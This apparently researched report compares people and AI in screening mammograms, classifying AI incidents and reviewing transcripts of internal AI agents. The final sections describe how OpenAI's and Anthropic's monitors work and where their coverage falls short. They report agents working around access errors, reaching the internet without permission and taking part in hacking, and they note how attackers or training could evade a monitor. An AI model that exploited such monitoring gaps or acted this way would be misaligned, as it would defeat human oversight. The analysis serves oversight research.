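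ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer because two radiologists and an AI read the same women's mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI and one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. The pair found about 6% more cancers than the AI alone. But radiologists discussed the AI's flags before recalling anyone, so "AI alone" means only that no human read the mammogram first. An extra reader will also nearly always find more cancers, so the comparison should also include false alarms.

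*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), which led to PRAIM, used old mammograms to simulate routing by the AI's confidence. In the simulation, the combination beat both radiologists alone and the AI alone.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity (healthy women cleared) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
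| Combination | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every alert. In PRAIM, they accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The simulated data also included only cancers that screening had found, so the simulation could not test the system on cancers that both radiologists had missed.

In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the records of 45,602 women and replaced the second radiologist's opinion with a Google AI's. Pairs of specialists then made the final decision on disputed cases, and at one of the two centres they judged every case that either reader had flagged. The researchers knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

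| Interval cancers flagged | By at least one reader | After the specialists' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| One person and the AI | 32.4% | 8.8% |

The AI greatly increased the number of future cancers flagged, but the specialists dismissed most of them. Overall, they overruled the AI wrongly on 93 women with cancer and rightly on 2,307 women without it. That is a good tradeoff if missing one of these cancers does less harm than about 25 unnecessary recalls.

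The specialists often had good reason to disagree with the AI, which had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cancers where they overruled it and the location was known. The same could happen with a monitor that correctly flags a transcript but cites a harmless command as evidence. A reviewer who checks that command will dismiss the flag and may miss the real incident elsewhere in the transcript.

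*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same AI system on its own flagged about 61% of cancers at these two centres, counting those diagnosed later. The AI and radiologist together, after the specialists' decisions, recalled 49%. The human decisions reduced false alarms but missed more cancers, so whether this pair counts as complementary depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

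### A system that learns when to defer

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, applied the learning-to-defer method with medical AI that was already on the market. Their system, CoDoC, uses the score an existing AI gives a case, not the image, to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or pass the case to a clinician. It uses past cases with known diagnoses to estimate the range of scores in which clinicians are more reliable than the AI.

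On historical British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers also tested it with five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. With three of them, it showed complementarity, reducing false positives by 5% to 15% compared with both the AI alone and the clinicians, without missing more cases. These results used opinions that clinicians had given before CoDoC existed, and clinicians might judge a case differently if they knew it had reached them because the AI could not settle it.

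Google's later British studies, by Kelly and colleagues and by Warren and colleagues, tested the AI as a second reader and did not use CoDoC. Warren and colleagues suggest a future form of deferral in which the AI's most confident flags would lead straight to a recall.

### Case workers and faulty risk scores

When the specialists overruled the AI, they removed many mistakes but also some correct flags. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to see whether workers in another field could tell good scores from bad ones. Staff there answer calls reporting possible child abuse and decide which to investigate. Since 2016, a statistical model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each call. For some time, the fault fed the model wrong inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

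*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores that staff should have seen. The tool had clearly influenced decisions, but staff were less likely to follow it when the score was faulty, even for the highest scores, which they could override only with a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

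In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model would have produced with correct inputs. Nobody knows how many of the overrides were right about the child. A score that contradicts the family's file is easier to spot than a mistake the model makes with accurate data. The result therefore supports giving incident reviewers their own access to logs and records, but it doesn't show that they would catch the mistakes a monitor makes with accurate data.

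### Retraining a security system on analysts' labels

*AI²: Training a big data machine to defend* (Veeramachaneni, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a security system that, unlike the machines in the studies above, learned from the people checking it. Each day, the system picked out the most unusual activity in a company's logs and showed it to an analyst, who labelled it as an attack or as harmless. A second model learned from these labels and helped choose what the analyst saw next.

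The test data covered three months and contained 3.6 billion log lines about 70.2 million users and other entities. The retrained system detected 2.92 times as many attacks as looking for unusual activity alone, with less than a fifth of the false positives. According to MIT's announcement, the system detected 85% of attacks, and an analyst might start with 200 events a day and need to check only 30 or 40 after a few days of training.

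Even at 200 events a day, an analyst would have labelled about 18,000 in three months, or one for every 3,900 entities. A small number of labels can therefore improve a monitor a great deal when the system selects useful cases to label. The earlier estimate for collecting incidents was less encouraging, because reviewers had to read millions of transcripts to find 500 incidents.

But this compares a machine before and after it learned from people. It doesn't show whether an analyst working with the finished system would have done better than the system alone. Security teams also have no equivalent of an interval cancer, so an attack that nobody discovered could not count as a miss.

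### Why people miss rare targets

The people in these systems were searching for something that was usually absent, which makes people worse at finding it. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They varied the share of pictures that contained a tool while keeping the difficulty of the pictures the same.

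| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

When tools were rare, people gave up sooner, answering "no" in less time than they typically needed to find a tool. Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) suggested that people also require stronger evidence before saying "yes". This *low-prevalence effect* is partly sensible, since a doubtful shape is less likely to be a tool when tools are rare, but it becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

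Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of rarity in a working breast clinic. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in one session, they missed 12%. Some of the difference may come from interruptions and time pressure in the clinic. Gur and colleagues had found no significant effect in a 2003 laboratory study of chest X-rays, in which the share of abnormal images ranged from 2% to 28%. But the clinic study is a better guide to real work, because radiologists in a laboratory know that nobody's treatment depends on their answers.

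Hernström and colleagues tried to use this tendency in the MASAI trial. They showed radiologists the AI's risk scores to make them more suspicious of high-risk mammograms and less likely to raise false alarms about low-risk ones. This works only if the scores are accurate, because a mammogram that shows cancer but gets a low score is read by only one radiologist, who expects to find nothing.

Reviewers of AI transcripts face similar conditions. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, the monitor flagged 5,090, of which 90 (about 1.8%) were real incidents. If the company's reviewers miss 12% of incidents in a balanced test set, it would expect them to confirm 79 of the 90. If they miss 30% in the real queue, as the radiologists did, they will confirm 63. Only about one in 100,000 of the unflagged transcripts is an incident, so people auditing those will have even less reason to stay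 alert.

The size of the effect may be different for long transcripts, since reading one differs from searching a picture. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Providing such practice would be easier for a company than raising the share of incidents in the queue. To make incidents 10% of the example queue, it would have to add about 470 seeded incidents, more than five for every real one.

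### What carries over to AI incidents

PRAIM's safety net should transfer well to transcript review. A reviewer could judge a transcript before seeing the monitor's rating and get an alert only if she had cleared a transcript rated highly suspicious. This also reduces the risk of over-reliance, because she has already formed her own opinion. It is practical only for transcripts that somebody would read anyway, which in most companies are a tiny share.

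MASAI's method of reducing human reading applies less directly to transcript monitoring, because its AI determined only whether a mammogram needed a second human reader, while a company's monitor determines whether anyone reads a transcript.

Companies will probably also need to adjust the monitor's cut-off after installing it. Kelly and colleagues set theirs using mammograms from 2016, then ran the AI silently in London clinics in 2023. It flagged 11% to 12% of women, while the first human reader flagged 4% to 5%. The researchers had to raise the cut-off within weeks. Newer X-ray machines had changed the AI's behaviour in the earlier data too. Companies replace their agents more often than hospitals replace X-ray machines, and each new agent may shift the monitor's scores.

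Much of the value of the screening studies comes from later diagnoses that reveal missed cancers, and AI monitoring often has no equivalent. MASAI's researchers learned about 175 missed cancers because the women fell ill and a cancer registry recorded it. If an agent copies a password and nobody ever uses it, no later record will show that the monitor missed it. The researchers also published their figures on interval cancers almost five years after the first mammogram. If a company waited that long to evaluate a monitor, it would no longer be using that monitor or the same agents.

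The same trial would be much harder to run on AI incidents because they are so rare. MASAI's AI group had 420 cancers, including those found later. If one transcript in 10,000 contained an incident, a company would need 4.2 million transcripts in each group to have as many. Even MASAI was too small to show whether interval cancers fell. Unlike hospitals, companies can run a monitor by itself on every transcript at little cost and without putting a patient at risk, so they can measure the AI-alone baseline that both large screening studies left out.

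Unlike a cancer, an attacker can also adapt to screening by rewriting a malicious instruction until the monitor stops flagging it. A company could cause a similar problem by accident if it trained its agents to avoid the monitor's flags, because the training would also reward misconduct that the monitor misses. The monitor may then detect a smaller share of this year's incidents than of last year's, even if neither it nor the reviewers have got worse.

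## Agreement studies of people and language models on AI incident records

Public records of AI incidents seldom include later evidence of whether a classification was correct, as later diagnoses do for missed cancers. For example, no later event will settle whether a deepfake did moderate or serious harm. Researchers therefore compare a language model's classifications with the opinions of people who read the same reports. High agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove accuracy, because people and a model can make the same mistake.

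### How public incident records are made

The AI Incident Database depends on people at every stage. Contributors send in news articles, legal filings and social media posts, mostly ones they happened to read, and editors decide whether each describes an incident. Under the database's editorial guide, a report is evidence and an incident is the editors' own account of what happened, so a second article about the same event usually joins the existing entry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions and 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors sent in 84% of the submissions.

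Editors of AI incident records often lack facts they need. According to Paeth and colleagues, some facts are unavailable to outsiders, and others are impossible to establish, such as whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. People who label incidents also interpret them differently. In one labelling project, better definitions and examples reduced these differences but didn't remove them.

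The OECD's monitor has no editors. It gets its articles from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. After the filtering described earlier, a language model labels each article separately as an incident, a hazard or neither, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes a summary of the event, compares it with the ten most similar events already recorded and decides whether to merge the event with any of them. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so it is likely to record later coverage as a separate incident.

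A search by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much the lack of editors can matter. They searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for American cases from 2024 and 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 85 matching entries, but only four individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The AI Incident Database had 14 matching entries, eight of which were individual cases. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had first filtered the OECD entries by category and may have lost some cases.

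The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents already in the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design, which sent two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The first produced a summary, a list of harms and a classification of the risk. The second rated the severity of each harm without the original reports, because journalists' commentary had contributed to errors. The tracker also stores a short justification for each decision, so people can see where it went wrong. Mylius's spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

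### The MIT pilot

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the reports on ten incidents and classified each incident under five taxonomies, using the instructions the models would get and no outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus label for each rating. The researchers compared the labels from eight models with the consensus labels. Four of the models were Anthropic's (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), and the others were GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5.

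| Taxonomy | What the raters decided | Ratings | Models compared with the human baseline, first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | How serious each of ten kinds of harm was | 100 | Several matched or beat it |
| EU AI Act risk level | Which of four legal risk levels applied | 10 | Much worse, four below zero |
| Causal | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and when | 30 | All beat it |
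| Domain | Which of 7 areas of risk | 10 | Most were close to it |
| Subdomain | Which of 24 narrower areas | 10 | Some fell short by about one incident |

The human baseline is the two reviewers' agreement with each other before their discussion. For the last three taxonomies, whose categories have no natural order, MIT used the share of identical answers. For the first two it also used *quadratic weighted kappa*, which takes account of how far apart two ratings are and of how often raters would agree by luck:

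kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance).

The chance figure assumes that each rater assigns levels to incidents at random, but uses each level as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The formula squares the differences between ratings, so if one rater picks the lowest of four levels and the other picks the highest, their disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level difference.

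Agreement between the reviewers was 0.31 on harm severity, conventionally labeled "fair", and 0.56 on EU risk level, labeled "moderate". A model that matches people on severity has therefore met a low standard. When two trained readers agree so little, the reports or the definitions may not support a single right answer.

Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B had negative scores on EU risk level. These scores may overstate the disagreement, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when raters give most incidents the same level. For example, two raters might choose the same level for eight of ten incidents and be one level apart on the other two. If each rated five incidents "limited" and five "high", kappa is 0.6. If each rated nine "high" and one "limited", but picked different incidents for "limited", kappa is −0.11. Still, negative scores for half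 the models suggest a problem with the instructions.

The researchers had Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, especially where the models disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the prompt. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined prompt, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five taxonomies. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer across three runs 94% of the time on average, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5, though consistent answers are not necessarily correct.

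The final scores came from the same ten incidents that the researchers had used to improve the prompt, so they are weak evidence of how the model will do on new ones. Choosing the best of several prompts also favors those that scored well by luck. If each of six prompts led a model to match the consensus on 60% of incidents on average, any one of them would have a 17% chance of matching on eight or more out of ten, but the chance that at least one did so could be as high as 67%. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some human-reviewed incidents for checking the tracker.

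### Why a consensus favours the model

MIT compared the models with the consensus but compared the reviewers with each other, which makes a model look better than an equally accurate person. On a yes-or-no question, two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of cases, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A model with the same accuracy agrees with a correct consensus on 80%, so it appears to beat the human baseline by 12 points. A model with 68% accuracy would match the baseline despite making 60% more errors than either person.

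The consensus won't always be correct, because the two reviewers may make the same mistake or settle a disagreement the wrong way. The next table keeps everyone's accuracy at 80% and assumes all errors are independent.

| Disagreements that discussion settles correctly | Accuracy of consensus | Model's agreement with consensus | Reviewers' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 68% | 68% |
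| 75% | 88% | 73% | 68% |
| 100% | 96% | 78% | 68% |

The model's advantage disappears only if discussion settles the reviewers' disagreements no better than chance, in which case there was no reason to use the consensus as the standard. Comparing each reviewer with the consensus instead would be unfair, because she helped write it. For a fair comparison, MIT could ask a third reviewer who took no part in the discussion to classify the same incidents, then compare both her and the model with the consensus.

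Mengesha and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the model as one more rater. They asked people and a small Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whether database entries matched a question about injuries involving self-driving cars or one about harmful chatbots. An entry counted as a full match if it involved both the right subject and kind of harm. The table gives average kappas between pairs of raters, with all disagreements counted equally.

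| | Person with person | Model with person |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars, right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving cars, right harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving cars, full match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots, right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots, right harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots, full match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

On full matches, the model agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, but it did much worse at recognising the relevant harm in the self-driving cases. One possible reason is that raters could answer "unclear" to the separate questions, while the full match treats "no" and "unclear" alike. The researchers call the test a sanity check, and only three people rated the first topic and four the second. One rater agreed perfectly with the model on full matches for chatbots, and the researchers suspect this person may have seen the model's labels.

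### What would test a combination

Both studies test whether a model can replace a reviewer. They don't test complementarity, because nobody classified an incident with the model's help. MIT could add a condition in which reviewers record their own answer, see the model's evidence or rating, and then decide again. It could score the reviewers alone, the model alone, and the reviewers with the model's help against labels from other people who had not seen the model's output. This would need far more than ten incidents, because a gain of five percentage points on ten incidents is only half an incident.

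Calling in a second reviewer only when the first disagreed with the model would reduce human work. If both reviewers and the model were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the second reviewer would read 32% of the incidents. The final answers would be right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three people, with fewer than half the human readings. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the reviewers and the model all depend on the same incomplete news reports, so their errors wouldn't be independent.

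### Linking new reports to known incidents

Editors also have to work out whether a new report concerns an incident already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool to help them, built using 3,805 reports about 815 incidents. A small language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The tool then ranks the known incidents by their similarity to the new report. The researchers trained it on three-quarters of the reports and tested it on 475 others.

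| Method | Right incident in top 3 | Right incident in top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 58.4% | 66.6% |
| Language model, titles only | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Language model, titles and descriptions | 98.2% | 99.0% |

At 98.2%, the top three suggestions would leave out the right incident for about nine of the 475 reports. The tool only suggests matches, and an editor decides. This division of work seems sensible because checking a few suggestions is quicker and less tedious for a person than comparing a report with 815 incidents.

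The test doesn't cover the editor's harder decision of whether a report describes a new incident. Every test report belonged to an incident in the database, so there was always a correct match. But with 815 incidents among 3,805 reports, about one report in five must have been the first about its incident and had nothing to link to. The tool would still rank existing incidents for such a report, and a hurried editor might accept a plausible one. The scores may also be too high because editors write an incident's description from its reports, possibly including the one in the test.

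The tool's top-three score rose unevenly as training data accumulated, although Russo and colleagues conclude that the tool improves consistently. As the training set grew in equal steps from 571 reports to 2,855, the score went from 92.1% to 94.0%, fell to 88.3%, then rose to 95.3% and stayed there. The top-ten score was 97.5% with both the smallest and the largest training sets. More data mainly helped to put the right incident higher on the list, which saves an editor some reading but recovers few links the tool would otherwise miss. The researchers haven't yet tested whether the tool makes editors faster or more accurate in their daily work.

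### An agent and a team searching for the same information

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a combination of people and models, though it covers company disclosures rather than incidents. The index scores AI developers on 100 questions, such as whether they disclose the energy used in training. Six companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, did not submit answers, so the researchers searched public sources for the information. They also gave the task to an AI agent built on Claude 4, with the same restrictions on sources.

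On average per company, the agent found relevant information that the people had missed on 13 questions, and the people found information that the agent had missed on 8. By this measure, the agent did better for five of the six companies and tied with the people for Alibaba. The agent was best at questions about how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the answers were scattered over many web pages. People were better at questions about training data and computing power, which usually required a close reading of a few technical documents.

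The researchers merged the two sets of findings into a more complete record than either search produced alone. This is complementarity if the only aim is to find as much as possible. But an extra search, like an extra reader of mammograms, will nearly always find more, so false leads matter too. The agent often returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and recognising this required expert knowledge. Wan and colleagues don't count these false leads or the hours spent checking them, so we can't tell whether a second human search or a second agent would have been more worthwhile. Members of the human team also judged whose findings were better, so the comparison wasn't blind.

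Once the information for all 13 companies was ready, two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Since people with the same material mostly reached the same verdict, this suggests that the agent helped mainly by finding the material. An incident database might benefit more from an agent that searches court records and foreign newspapers than from one that gives a second opinion on reports already in the database.

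### Why more reports need not mean more risk

Even perfect classification wouldn't make a database a reliable measure of risk. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of recorded incidents mixes three things together:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms recorded.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held, and the harm rate is the amount of harm per opportunity. The recorded share, meaning the share of cases that reach the database, depends on six steps: somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and disclose it, and then the database's maintainers have to find the report and accept it as relevant. If half the cases pass each step, 1.6% reach the database. If 60% pass each step, 4.7% do, so the count triples with no change in harm. Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking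 users of a well-known product is the most likely to be recorded. A credit-scoring model that quietly penalises some neighbourhoods in a poor country may never appear in the database.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated exposure and harm separately for two kinds of incident in the United States.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car crashes reported to the regulator | 537 | 1,021 |
| Miles driven by self-driving cars | 57 million | 187 million |
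| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |
| Chatbot conversations seeking support over suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Those in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

In both cases, total harm rose while the harm rate fell. The crash figures are more reliable because companies must report crashes to the regulator, although the researchers had to extrapolate the mileage for 2025. The chatbot estimate relies on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on the company's tests of how its models respond. The researchers applied these figures to every chatbot on the market. The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its successive models on deliberately difficult conversations. Both percentages are probably too high for ordinary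 conversations, and the trend may not hold for other companies.

Sometimes the data don't show whether incidents are rising or falling. Recorded breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between two annual reports from the telecoms company Verizon, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attributed the fall to noise and changes in who supplied data to Verizon, and declined to classify the trend in AI-enabled attacks on such firms. When no usable data exist, their method is to have experts estimate a plausible range, and to abstain if the highest value is more than 100 times the lowest.

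People and models can also underrate some harms when they judge incidents one at a time. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which generated sexualised images of people who had not consented, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but together they would rate 4 or 5. A reviewer and a model that rated each image separately could agree perfectly and both underrate the harm. Gomez and colleagues recommend grouping incidents with a common cause and, for continuous harms, watching for abnormal changes in the rate.

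A model that predicts next year's incident count from these databases is partly predicting what journalists will cover. An expert can correct for this if she knows that usage has tripled or that a new law requires companies to report incidents, but she needs usage figures that developers rarely publish. A company monitoring its own agents has an easier task because it knows how many transcripts they produced, although it must still estimate how many incidents everyone missed.

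## Developers' figures on monitoring their own AI agents

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how they monitor the AI agents they use internally. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* (2026), Anthropic has roughly 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time, and uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources for safety monitoring. People review only a tiny fraction of what those agents do.

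### From transcript to reviewer

Most of this monitoring happens after an agent has finished a session. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) explains that a language model at OpenAI then reads the whole transcript, including the user's requests, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The model looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules. Within 30 minutes it gives the session a category and a severity level, and it alerts staff to suspicious cases.

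Anthropic's monitors raise far more flags than its reviewers could read, so automated filters remove likely false alarms, an AI summarises the rest, and researchers review a small selection.

An incident can get lost at any of these steps. The share of incidents that a person finally confirms is

share monitored × share flagged × share that survives the filter × share the reviewer recognises,

where each term counts only the incidents that got through the step before. If the first two shares were 90% and the last two 80%, people would confirm only 52% of incidents, even though no single step looks bad.

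The two companies have published figures on the first step and some test results on the second. In one test, OpenAI's monitor caught every case where agents tried to sabotage code, though the company says the test was easier than real use in several respects. Much less is known about the last two steps. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that Anthropic "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summaries or human review. The report adds that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

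### The two companies' figures

*How We Monitor Internal Coding Agents for Misalignment*, published by OpenAI in March 2026, reports that the company's system monitored tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. No real session reached the highest severity level, which is meant for rare and serious misconduct such as an agent coherently pursuing a hidden plan.

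Pistillo and colleagues combine Anthropic's figures from two documents, a risk report covering February to July 2026 and a September post on the pace of AI development. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50. The flagged transcripts make up one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
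| Period | Five months to March 2026 | February to September 2026 |
| Monitor | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 |
| Transcripts | Tens of millions in all | 50–100 million a week (implied) |
| Flags | About 1,000 moderate alerts in all | About 100,000 a week |
| Cases passed to people | About 46 a week | About 50 a week |
| Share passed to people | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 2 million |

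The figures in the last row are approximate. OpenAI's range is wide only because "tens of millions" could mean from 10 million to nearly 100 million. Anthropic's flag rate covers only its most-used internal platform, and its number of reviews may come from an earlier period than its number of flags. The two companies may also count transcripts differently. Even so, people at Anthropic clearly see a much smaller share of transcripts than people at OpenAI do.

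Both companies send about 50 cases a week to people, although Anthropic seems to have at least ten times as many transcripts. This may be a coincidence, or each company may have set its threshold according to how much a small team could read. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) put Anthropic's figure at roughly thirty summaries a week, so human review has probably grown since. The agents' work has grown much faster. An Anthropic staff study described by Inc. Russia (2026) found that agents' total working hours first passed those of employees in March and were six times as high by August.

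Developers also differ in how much traffic they monitor. OpenAI said in March that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. Anthropic monitors some kinds of traffic in full and samples others, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is. One monitor covers everything that agents on the common platforms write in their extended reasoning mode, but not the prompts they were responding to. A second monitor covers both prompts and responses for 25% of the high-impact tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools, and about 0.02% of the rest.

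Sampling at 0.2% is enough to detect a common problem but not a rare one. If no other monitor read that traffic, a monitor that recognised 90% of the incidents it read would catch fewer than two in every thousand incidents. The same misconduct would have to happen about 385 times before there was an even chance of catching it at least once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

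### Checking the monitor against employees' reports

OpenAI also compared its monitor with employees' own incident reports. The monitor had flagged every incident they reported, as well as others that would probably have gone unnoticed.

This is good evidence of augmentation, but if anything it counts against complementarity. The monitor caught every incident that employees reported, as well as some they had missed. Judging by these figures, OpenAI would have detected just as many incidents without employee reports.

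The comparison is much less informative about the monitor's sensitivity. One reason is that a perfect score on only a few reports is weak evidence. A monitor that flags all of ten randomly chosen incidents could still be missing about a quarter of all incidents (at the 95% confidence level). If it flags all of a hundred, it is probably missing no more than 3%.

The bigger problem is that employees' reports aren't a random sample. People report what they happen to notice, such as a missing file or a strange message, and these incidents are probably easy for a monitor to detect too. Suppose there were 200 incidents, 100 conspicuous and 100 subtle. The monitor flags all the conspicuous ones and 40 of the subtle ones, and employees report 20 of the conspicuous ones. The monitor has flagged everything employees reported but missed 60 incidents, or 30% of the total. Nobody would know about those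 60, because neither the monitor nor the employees flagged them.

What OpenAI counts as a flag also matters. If a low-severity flag is enough, OpenAI might credit the monitor with catching an incident that no reviewer would have opened.

Anthropic's later search of its own records has a similar limitation. In September 2026, the company reported scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that agents had reached the internet when they weren't supposed to. A first scan for things like web addresses picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about, which suggests it would catch others of the same kind. But an earlier search had missed a whole set of transcripts with internet access, which the company discovered only while gathering records for outside investigators.

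OpenAI also found no cases at the highest severity level, but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of such cases its monitor catches. If it catches all of them, there were none, but there could have been up to about 30 if it catches only 10%, and up to about 300 if it catches 1%. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how many incidents its monitor misses in ordinary use.

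### What the reviewers can add

Reviewers who see only filtered flags can dismiss false alarms but can't catch incidents that the monitor missed or the filter removed. At Anthropic, software handles about 99,950 of each week's 100,000 flags without human review. If 200 of the 100,000 were real incidents, even skilled reviewers who read 50 transcripts could confirm at most a quarter of them.

Reviewers could still improve on the monitor by getting those 50 cases right. To show this, a company would have to publish how often reviewers overrule the monitor and how often they are right to do so. The numbers of alerts and reviews are not enough. OpenAI's deliberate tests could have helped, since the company knew which sessions were tests, but readers can't tell from a count of alerts how many tests the monitor or the reviewers missed.

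People also work out why an incident happened, which detection scores don't measure. One OpenAI agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. Staff found that the wording of the agent's instructions had encouraged this, and they changed the wording. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. A company might reasonably keep reviewers to find such causes even if they never improved on the monitor's verdicts.

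### Do people read enough?

The main argument for having machines do most of the reading is the number of transcripts. Reading 50 million a week at one minute each would take more than 20,000 full-time staff, and Anthropic employs just over 3,500 people. Its staff study estimated that even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything her own agents produced. The Decoder (2026) reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

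Outside investigators have run into the same problem. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that three people working with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents. They called manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They found AI agents unreliable at this kind of investigation and were not confident they would have noticed if the model had lied to them.

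OpenAI also argues that showing people only suspicious sessions protects employees' privacy.

Critics reply that human review may become a formality under these conditions. Pistillo and colleagues argue that when people face more AI output than they can review, they must either approve it without proper scrutiny or hand the review to more AI agents. They cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure alone doesn't show how much the agents influenced people, because some would have chosen the same option anyway.

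*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is about users who have to approve their agents' actions. They face constant requests for permission, and many stop paying close attention. Over time they may also lose the skills needed to notice a mistake. In Inc. Russia's article, a Drexel University professor says that an AI system can work reliably for months, so people learn that checking it rarely changes anything.

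The Oxford and SaferAI researchers whose analysis Help Net Security describes also have two concerns about code review. An agent usually submits its work with an explanation, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to accept it. The monitor's risk score may also arrive after someone has approved the code.

These criticisms apply better to employees supervising their own agents than to the safety staff who read flags. Reading fifty transcripts a week at half an hour each takes 25 hours, less than one full-time job, so the safety staff have no obvious need to rush. Tired employees could still weaken the whole system in a way that is easy to overlook. If they stop noticing incidents, they will report fewer, and a monitor will more easily flag everything they report.

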